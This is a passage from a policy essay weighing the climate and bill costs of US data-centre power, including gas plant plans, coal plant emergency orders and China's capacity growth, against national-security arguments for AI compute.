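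Two groups have estimated emissions from smaller sets of these plants. Day and Chediak (2026), in *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%*, estimate that 99 proposed plants would emit about 318 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if they ran for a normal number of hours. Nelder puts the combined capacity of these plants at 126 gigawatts. The Environmental Integrity Project's *The Power Behind AI* (2026) estimates that 74 plants would emit nearly 662 million tons of greenhouse gases, or about 600 million tonnes if these are American short tons. That is about what the 74 plants would emit if they ran constantly.

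Most of these plants may never be built. Developers often propose the same data centre in several places to see which offers the best terms. The IEA finds that only about a fifth of the onsite gas projects in the United States have begun clearing land or building. It expects such plants to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States. The last two rows of the table apply Day and Chediak's emissions per gigawatt to the other estimates of capacity.

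| Estimate | Gas capacity | Emissions a year | Compared with US power plants in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Integrity Project, 74 plants | 143 GW | about 600 million tonnes | 40% |
| Day and Chediak, 99 plants | 126 GW | 318 million tonnes | 21% |
| All plans counted by Global Energy Monitor | 189 GW | about 480 million tonnes | 32% |
| What the IEA expects by 2030 | 15–27 GW | 38–68 million tonnes | 3–5% |

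The IEA's range is the best guide to this decade. The larger numbers are useful as a warning of what companies would build if they could get the equipment and still wanted the power. Forecasts for the following decade differ just as widely. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, projects that US data centres could take up 44% of the power-sector emissions allowed under an American climate target in 2035. That would be about 350 million tonnes, as much as the IEA expects from data centres worldwide.

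A shortage of gas turbines is one reason for the gap between plans and construction. Orders rose 70% in 2025, and manufacturers can't keep up. An onsite plant also needs more turbines than a plant on the grid, because it can't draw on other plants when a turbine breaks down. The IEA estimates that developers have to install 30 to 70% more capacity than the data centre needs.

A shortage of turbines can also delay the switch from coal to gas. A one-gigawatt gas plant that runs 60% of the time produces about 5.3 terawatt-hours a year. Using it to replace a coal plant cuts annual emissions by about 2.8 million tonnes, while using it to supply a new data centre adds about 2.2 million. For each year a country has to wait for a turbine to replace coal, it therefore emits about 2.8 million tonnes more than it would have. Switching to gas is a realistic choice for many countries with coal plants,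 though environmentalists who oppose all new gas would not count the delay as a loss.

Clean energy projects compete with data centres for transformers and grid connections. The World Economic Forum's *Can we turn data centre energy demand into a strategic asset?* (2026) notes that Belgian regulators have discussed limiting connections for new data centres, and that even grid operators in the Nordic countries, which have plenty of clean power, expect capacity to tighten sooner than planned. This weakens the reply that data centres pay for their own supply. A company can pay for a solar farm that would not otherwise have been built and still take a transformer or a place in the connection queue that another clean energy project needed.

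Scarcity can also encourage investment. Factories that expand to meet orders from data centres will later sell transformers to wind farms too. The IEA thinks the AI boom could speed up innovation and construction in the power sector if spending continues and governments support it. Whether this makes up for the delays depends on how long the shortages last.

### Delayed closures in Illinois

Illinois faces this trade-off. In 2021 the state passed a law to close its fossil fuel plants and reach carbon-free electricity by 2045, but officials did not foresee the growth of data centres. A state study published in December 2025 called them the "primary driver" of rising demand, according to Capitol Fax's *Illinois agencies warn of coming electricity shortages* (2026).

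On 16 November 2026 Illinois state agencies proposed keeping 11 gas- and oil-fired plants open for up to three years longer, until 2033. Miller (2026) reports in *Isabel’s morning briefing* that the agencies expect the north of the state to run short of capacity from 2030 and the rest as early as 2027. The proposal is a draft, open for comment until 15 January 2027, after which the agencies will send a final version to the state's utility regulator (Illinois Power Agency, *RA Mitigation Plan*, 2026).

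*AI data centers block pollution and climate efforts in Illinois* (Chase, 2026) makes a stronger claim than the proposal warrants. The 11 plants are "peakers", which run only when demand is highest, such as on very hot afternoons. A 100-megawatt gas peaker running for 5% of the year emits roughly 20,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so keeping 11 such plants for a few more years would add little to the state's total. Neighbours have more reason to object. Mayra Mendez, who runs the local group Clean Power Lake County, complains in Focal News' *State Reports* (2026) that the peakers in Waukegan give off strong smells that burn the nose. The agencies also decided against recommending new gas plants, and want to keep the state's nuclear reactors and get more power out of existing plants.

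Flexible demand could help most with peakers, because the state would need fewer of them if data centres cut their power use during the few hours when the grid is short. A data centre that stopped completely for 100 hours a year would lose only 1.1% of its running time. The IEA suggests that grid operators offer faster connections to data centres that agree to such cuts.

Owners have a reason to resist interruptions, since the chips cost far more than the power. A $30,000 chip that lasts four years costs about 86 cents an hour, while the electricity to run it costs perhaps 12 cents, so nobody would switch it off just to save on electricity. But a developer who could open a year earlier by accepting 100 hours of interruption would gain much more than it lost. Offering a faster connection is therefore likely to work better than raising the price of electricity.

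Illinois legislators have been negotiating legislation to limit the effects of data centres on water, energy and electricity bills. The talks have stalled, and a short session in January is the last chance to pass it, according to *Negotiations Over Illinois Data Center Regulations Stall* (Gopal, 2026).

### The "adaptation trap"

It seems obvious that more clean power would make AI cleaner. Gui and Dai (2026), in *Power Couple?*, argue that it can do the reverse. In their model, a government first decides how much renewable capacity to provide for AI. A developer then chooses how capable to make its AI, on a scale x from 0 to 1, where 1 is the frontier. The developer earns

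θxᵞ − (average price of energy) × kxᵟ

where θ is what customers would pay for frontier AI and k is the energy it needs. The exponent γ measures how steeply the value rises with capability, and δ how steeply the energy use rises. (Gui and Dai write these exponents as λ and 1 + α.) Renewable power is cheaper than fossil power but limited, so the developer uses it first.

If γ is at least as large as δ, most of the value comes from reaching the frontier, and the developer does best by either building frontier AI or using only the clean power available. Suppose that frontier AI is worth $7 billion and needs 100 terawatt-hours, and that anything less capable is worth much less. Clean power costs 5 cents a kilowatt-hour and fossil power 9 cents. With no clean power, the energy bill would be $9 billion, so the developer builds nothing. If the government provides 50 terawatt-hours of clean power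 and the developer buys the other 50 from fossil plants, the bill falls to $7 billion. The developer can now afford to build frontier AI, so the new clean power has caused about 20 million tonnes of emissions if the fossil plants burn gas.

A government might accept that frontier AI gets some of its power from fossil fuels because AI can help people adapt to climate change, for example through better storm forecasts. That help is worth more as the climate worsens, which gives the government more reason to support frontier AI despite its emissions. Gui and Dai call this the adaptation trap. If energy use rises more steeply than value, the developer is more sensitive to energy prices, and a worsening climate can instead push the government to provide enough clean power for all of AI's needs.

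Gui and Dai use approximate American figures in the model. Frontier AI is worth about $109 billion and needs 326 terawatt-hours, which would cost about $29 billion even if all of it came from fossil fuels. The developer builds frontier AI whatever the government does, and renewable contracts supply only 0.6% of its power. Fossil power would have to cost nearly four times as much before the supply of clean power limited the developer's choice. At the model's rate of emissions, that would take a carbon price of around $680 a tonne, about 17 times the value of climate damage assumed in the model. With figures meant to resemble China, renewables supply about 72% of the developer's power.

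The 0.6% is not a believable forecast, because American companies already buy a lot of clean power, partly for the sake of their reputations. Gui and Dai also warn that they estimated the steepness of AI's value from only three yearly observations per region, and that other methods could reverse their results for China and Europe, though not for the United States. They assume that AI can reduce climate damage by up to 15%, a figure from a consultancy. Their finding that energy costs developers little compared with what AI is worth to them is more solid, and it implies that moderate changes in energy prices will do little to slow them. A rule requiring new data centres to bring new clean power supply would address the problem more directly.

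### Whether AI could save more energy than it uses

The most hopeful reply to the climate objection is that AI will cut emissions elsewhere by more than it adds. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035 if industries adopted them widely. That is 3% of the energy the world's consumers use, or about 3,600 terawatt-hours, nearly four times what all data centres may use in 2030. These uses include finding faults in power grids, running factories more efficiently and getting more out of existing transmission lines. A 2024 study by Ding and colleagues, described in AI World, found that AI control of heating and cooling could cut the energy use of commercial buildings by more than a tenth.

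The IEA finds that energy companies lack the skills to achieve much of this potential saving. The agency also estimates that economic growth caused by AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035, which might cancel the whole saving. It adds that energy policies and technologies will affect demand far more than this extra growth.

Timing further weakens the reply. Sterman points out that AI raises emissions now, whereas the savings will come only after inventions have been developed, funded and adopted around the world. Carbon dioxide emitted in the meantime keeps warming the planet, and later savings will not restore melted ice or burned forests. At the launch of the data centre pledge in November, the United Nations climate chief, Simon Stiell, said that promises of future savings "cannot excuse rising pollution now".

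The type of AI that produces the savings also matters. Beyond Fossil Fuels (2026), a campaign group, sorts claims about AI's climate benefits by the type of AI involved and compares them with the electricity each type uses. Software that adjusts a building's heating or predicts a wind farm's output can be small, and companies were using such programs before the first large language models. A government could pay for all of them without building any gigawatt-scale data centres. The savings would count in favour of the largest data centres only if frontier models made discoveries that smaller programs could not, such as a way to make much cheaper batteries.

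## Whether national security justifies the energy spent on AI

People who want AI to have priority over other users of electricity usually base their case on national security rather than on the energy AI might save. Premise 5 therefore depends on whether the security gained is worth what the country gives up for it. The Trump administration has used security to justify its energy policy since January 2025, though its orders favour fossil fuels more consistently than they favour AI.

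### Energy policy in the name of security

President Trump declared a national energy emergency on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Declaring a National Energy Emergency* (2025), he called the country's "insufficient energy production" an extraordinary threat to national security. He told agencies to use every lawful emergency power to speed up energy projects, including through faster Clean Water Act permits and Endangered Species Act reviews. He did not name AI, and his closest reference was to the energy needed "to power the next generation of technology". A Bloomberg Government commentary, *Trump’s Energy Emergency Enables Urgent Infrastructure Moves* (2025), nonetheless treats AI as the reason for the declaration. Trump defined energy as oil, gas, coal, uranium, biofuels, geothermal heat, moving water and critical minerals,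 which leaves out wind and solar.

Trump did name AI in a July 2025 order on faster permits and federal land for data centres that draw more than 100 megawatts. *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) gives his reasons as national security, prosperity and scientific leadership. He told the Interior and Energy departments to offer sites, the defense secretary to lease land on military bases, and the Commerce Department to arrange loans, grants and tax incentives. Federal aid that covers less than half of a project's cost would not normally trigger an environmental review. The equipment that qualifies for help includes gas turbines and coal, nuclear and geothermal power equipment, but Trump again left out wind and solar. He also revoked an order President Biden had signed six months earlier, which asked developers on federal land to add enough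 new clean power to match their use.

In April 2026 Trump invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president support industries the armed forces depend on. In the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act*, he called reliable coal supplies and round-the-clock power plants essential to national defence. Without enough coal power, he wrote, the country would lack the stable electricity that military bases, industry and technologies such as AI need. The energy secretary may now buy equipment or finance projects to help provide it. Trump signed four similar documents on oil, gas, grid equipment and large energy projects, according to Akin Gump's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department of Energy Action*. The one on grid equipment could help wind and solar farms as well as data centres.

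Energy Secretary Wright has also kept about half a dozen coal plants open. The best-known, the 1,420-megawatt J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan, was due to close on 31 May 2025. Eight days earlier, Wright used a law meant for emergencies to order it to stay available for 90 days, and he has kept renewing the order. He named AI in the sixth version, the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-39* of August 2026. He cited a forecast that the grid would not meet demand from AI data centres and other industry, and the plant owner's agreement to supply one gigawatt to a new data centre. He also mentioned that more than twenty AI companies operate in Michigan, which is poor evidence because a company's computers may be in another state. Most of his reasons had little to do with AI. They included winter storms, the closure of other plants and the grid operator's thin reserves.

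On 11 September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled unanimously that the department had exceeded its authority. Judge Cornelia Pillard called the emergency power "a narrow, last-resort backstop", according to PBS News' *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open* (2026). Despite the ruling, Wright issued a seventh order two months later.

### How fast the United States and China add power

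The security argument for more electricity doesn't depend on these orders. American companies have most of the world's AI chips but can't always find power for them, while China has power to spare and too few chips. If China got enough chips before the United States got enough power, the American lead in compute would shrink. In *The Race to Power Data Centers*, Wagner, Hoyos Arango and Farchi Behar (2026) of Columbia Business School agree that energy already limits the growth of AI in the United States, because companies build data centres faster than utilities can connect them.

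China added 543 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025* (2026). The United States added 53 gigawatts, according to the EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). The table's 2026 figure for China is the total capacity at the end of October, reported in Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026), minus the total at the end of 2025, reported in Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026).

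| New capacity, gigawatts | China, 2025 | China, January–October 2026 | United States, 2025 | United States, planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 | about 130 | 27 | 43 |
| Wind | 119 | about 70 | under 6 | 12 |
| Coal, gas and other | 109 | about 70 | at least 5 | 7 |
| Batteries | counted separately | counted separately | 15 | 24 |
| Total | 543 | about 270 | 53 | 86 |

China therefore added about ten times as much as the United States in 2025, or 14 times as much without the American batteries, which store electricity but don't produce it. The Chinese total includes rooftop solar panels and the American one doesn't, so the true ratio is somewhat lower. Solar construction in China slowed sharply in 2026.

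Most of China's new power plants are not for AI. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* forecasts that Chinese demand will grow by 5.5% in 2026, mainly because of factories and electric vehicles, compared with nearly 2% in the United States. Even so, China probably has enough spare generating capacity for more data centres. Yicai reports that the average Chinese power plant ran for 214 fewer hours in the first ten months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. Part of that fall only reflects the growing share of solar farms, which generate nothing at night.

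Building faster will not give China much more compute while it is short of chips, but electricity would matter far more to the contest if Huawei could make enough good chips.

Connecting new power plants to the grid is also part of the American problem. In the grid region that includes Michigan and much of the Midwest, power projects totaling 87 gigawatts have signed connection agreements but are not yet running, according to the Department of Energy. That is about as much capacity as developers planned to build nationwide in 2026. Faster permits and more transformers would help bring these plants into use, whatever their energy source.

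### Whether the shortage favours fossil fuels

If the United States needs power quickly, it matters how soon each kind of plant can start. Solar, wind and batteries make up 92% of the capacity planned for 2026, and gas only 7%. Some of that capacity will be late. Developers planned 64 gigawatts for 2025, according to the EIA's *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity will come from solar* (2025), but finished 53. New gas plants take even longer. In his August order, Wright himself cited a report that buyers wait one to seven years for a gas turbine.

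However, capacity figures overstate how much electricity solar farms produce relative to gas plants. The law firm Foley & Lardner points out that gas plants run for much more of the year. If a solar farm produces a quarter of its maximum on average, a data centre that draws one gigawatt day and night needs four gigawatts of panels. It also needs batteries that can power it for perhaps 16 hours, and another source for a run of cloudy days. Supporters of gas and coal are right that a data centre can't run on new solar panels alone.

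Gas will probably matter more later in the decade. In *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector*, Taylor and Reolfi (2026) of the Environmental Defense Fund find that the gas plants now planned would produce about as much electricity as the planned wind and solar farms. Developers cancelled 4.7% of planned clean capacity in 2025 and 2.9% of planned fossil capacity. Taylor and Reolfi attribute the shift partly to federal policy, so the shift doesn't show which source developers would prefer if the government treated them equally.

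An existing coal plant is the fastest option because it is already built. The Campbell plant produced 1.43 terawatt-hours between January and May 2026, an average of about 395 megawatts, or 28% of its capacity. That would power roughly 280,000 H100s. The solar farms planned for 2026 would average about 11 gigawatts, or 27 times as much, but Campbell can run when there is no sun or wind. The Energy Department says Campbell supplied more than 650 megawatts every day during the storms of early 2026.

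A government that mainly wanted more compute soon would therefore back solar power, batteries and transmission lines, and might keep some old plants in reserve for the worst days. It would have no reason to leave wind and solar out of its definition of energy. Wagner and colleagues think the administration wants to hold back renewables and rescue fossil fuels, and the wording of its orders supports that view.

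### Security first, climate first, or both

Those who put security first argue that a lost lead in AI might be permanent, whereas a country can replace a gas plant later. Kwon and Jensen, writing for CSIS, treat control of compute and energy as strategic terrain, and would have Army Reserve and National Guard engineers help build energy projects as well as data centres. Supporters of this position don't have to share Wright's view that there is no climate crisis. They can accept that emissions are harmful and still point out that if data centres' extra electricity in 2030 replaced gas-fired power instead, it could prevent 190 million tonnes of emissions, only about 0.5% of the carbon dioxide the world emits from energy each year.

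Almost any source of emissions looks small by that measure, so the comparison is a weak argument by itself. The claim that the harm is temporary is also doubtful, because companies sign long contracts for gas power, and Wagner and colleagues warn that the plants may outlast the AI work they were built for.

Others answer that climate change also threatens security. A panel of retired American generals and admirals called it a "threat multiplier" in 2007, meaning that droughts, floods and food shortages make existing conflicts worse. Climate change also threatens military bases directly. Hurricane Michael wrecked much of Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida in 2018, and rebuilding it was expected to cost about $5 billion, though nobody can attribute a single storm entirely to warming. On this view, a government that burns more coal to stay ahead in AI reduces one security threat but worsens another.

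The evidence suggests that climate has less effect on war than some campaigners imply. In 2019, Katharine Mach and colleagues asked 11 experts on climate and conflict how much the climate had affected the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. The experts' best estimates ranged from 3 to 20%, and they thought poverty and weak government mattered much more. They expected the effect to grow as the planet warms. But AI adds only a small part of that warming, so limiting its emissions would bring only a small part of the security that a stable climate provides.

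Clean power such as solar has another security benefit, because it needs no fuel shipments that an enemy could blockade. The IEA reports that war in the Middle East disrupted shipments of liquefied gas through the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 and drove gas prices in Asia and Europe to their highest level since 2022–23. Renewables helped to reduce the impact. American wholesale electricity prices stayed broadly stable, so this benefit is a stronger argument for clean power in Japan or Germany than in the United States.

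A third group thinks the United States does not have to choose between AI and the climate, because a chip adds as much to national security on wind power as on coal. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta already account for more than half of new renewable energy deals in the United States, according to Wagner and colleagues. Biden's order on federal land took the same approach. But a new wind farm that powers AI could have supplied other users instead, unless it would not otherwise exist. The two goals also conflict when a developer can get gas power this year but would have to wait three years for clean power. So the third group is right about much of what the United States will build, but not about every data centre that a company wants to open next year.

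### The comparison in money

Economists price emissions using the social cost of carbon, an estimate of all the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide, including lost harvests, flooding and deaths from heat. The US Environmental Protection Agency put it at $190 in 2023. Most of the damage lies far in the future, so the estimate depends heavily on how much weight future losses get. The agency reached $190 by discounting them at 2% a year, while a rate of 2.5% gave $120 and a rate of 1.5% gave $340. The government had used $51 since 2021, and the economists Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated more than $1,000 in 2024. The Trump administration has told agencies to avoid using any such figure unless the law requires it.

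The table applies three of these prices to emissions estimates from the discussion of AI's electricity use.

| Emissions a year by 2030 | At $51 a tonne | At $190 | At $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI servers in the United States, 24–44 million tonnes | $1.2–2.2 billion | $4.6–8.4 billion | $24–44 billion |
| Growth of the world's data centres, if the power had replaced gas, 190 million tonnes | $10 billion | $36 billion | $190 billion |
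| The same growth, if the power had replaced coal, 440 million tonnes | $22 billion | $84 billion | $440 billion |

The American row is the fairest test of an American security argument, since data centres in China or those that stream films do nothing for the American lead in AI. But $36 billion is a useful high figure for testing the argument. Suppose that more compute makes some disaster less likely. The benefit exceeds the climate damage if

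fall in the yearly chance of the disaster > yearly climate damage ÷ loss from the disaster

Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion. To outweigh $36 billion of climate damage, AI computing power would have to cut the yearly chance of such a war by 0.36 percentage points. A cut of less than 0.1 points would outweigh the damage from American AI servers alone. For a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, the chance would have to fall by 3.6 points to outweigh the $36 billion.

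These thresholds look low, and someone who believes premises 2 to 4 will think AI easily clears them. But if the benefit depends on all three premises being true, and each has an even chance given the ones before it, the chance of the benefit is only one in eight. To meet the threshold, AI would then have to reduce the chance of a Taiwan war by 2.9 percentage points instead of 0.36.

More compute might also make a disaster more likely, by frightening a rival into sabotage or an attack, or by hurrying the release of AI that nobody can control. If it raised the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster by half a percentage point, the expected loss would be $50 billion a year, more than the climate damage at $190 a tonne. Nobody can estimate AI's effect on the chance of war that precisely, or even be sure whether compute raises or lowers it. Comparing the sums therefore can't settle whether the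 energy is justified, but it does show that the carbon cost is small beside the possible gains and losses in security. A government should therefore worry more about whether a race makes the country safer than about the emissions.

The answer also depends on how much compute security requires. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents would draw about 2.4 gigawatts if they were all H100s. Running them all year on gas power would emit about 9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, causing $1.6 billion of climate damage at $190 a tonne. A country could therefore keep a leading developer at the frontier with modest climate damage. By the same reasoning, national security doesn't justify the much larger amount of electricity used to make videos and recommend products.

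The choice of fuel is easier to judge, because it doesn't depend on premises 2 to 4. At $190 a tonne, gas power causes about 7.8 cents of climate damage per kilowatt-hour and coal power about 18 cents. If new clean power were available just as soon, it would be worth paying up to 7.8 cents more per kilowatt-hour to avoid gas. Companies could afford much of that. An extra 5 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost a one-gigawatt data centre $440 million a year, about 8% of the yearly cost of its chips if they are $30,000 H100s that last four years. Where clean power would take longer, the government would have to judge how much the delay would harm security, which again depends on how long a lead lasts, and that is uncertain.

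### Who pays

Neither side of this calculation accounts for who bears the costs. Keeping Campbell open had cost about $259 million by September 2026, according to PBS News. Its owner had spent more than $300 million by November, according to *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026). Opponents of the orders expect households and businesses across the Midwest to pay through their electricity bills. If gas plants would otherwise have supplied the power, Campbell also adds about 1.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or $350 million of climate damage.

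The department says its emergency orders prevented blackouts and probably saved hundreds of lives. American agencies commonly value a life saved at about $13 million, so even 100 lives would be worth more than Campbell's yearly climate damage and running costs combined. The estimate of lives saved is the department's own and covers all the plants under orders, so Campbell's share is unclear. Still, the best argument for keeping the plant is that it prevents deaths in winter storms, which is unrelated to leading in AI.

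Data centres can raise bills even without an emergency order. Wagner and colleagues report that wholesale electricity near some data centres costs as much as 267% more than it did five years earlier, and that utilities pass on the cost of new lines and substations to households. New Jersey, Georgia and Oregon have proposed charging data centres separately. Utilities in Ohio and Virginia make data centres pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. Such rules matter most if the AI boom ends early, because other customers would otherwise pay for power plants and lines that nobody needs.

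The social cost of carbon leaves out the harm that air pollution does to people living near the plants. In Memphis, xAI powered its Colossus data centre partly with gas turbines on trailers. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 of them and said none had an air permit. Local officials treated the turbines as temporary equipment that did not need a permit for the first year, and in July they gave the company a permit for 15. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and the neighbourhoods nearby already had some of the worst air in the city.

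If compute protects the whole country, taxpayers should cover the extra cost, as they did for the Manhattan Project. The Defense Production Act lets the government pay with public money, which Congress can debate and limit. The Campbell orders instead charge electricity customers in one region, who had no vote on whether the security was worth the price.
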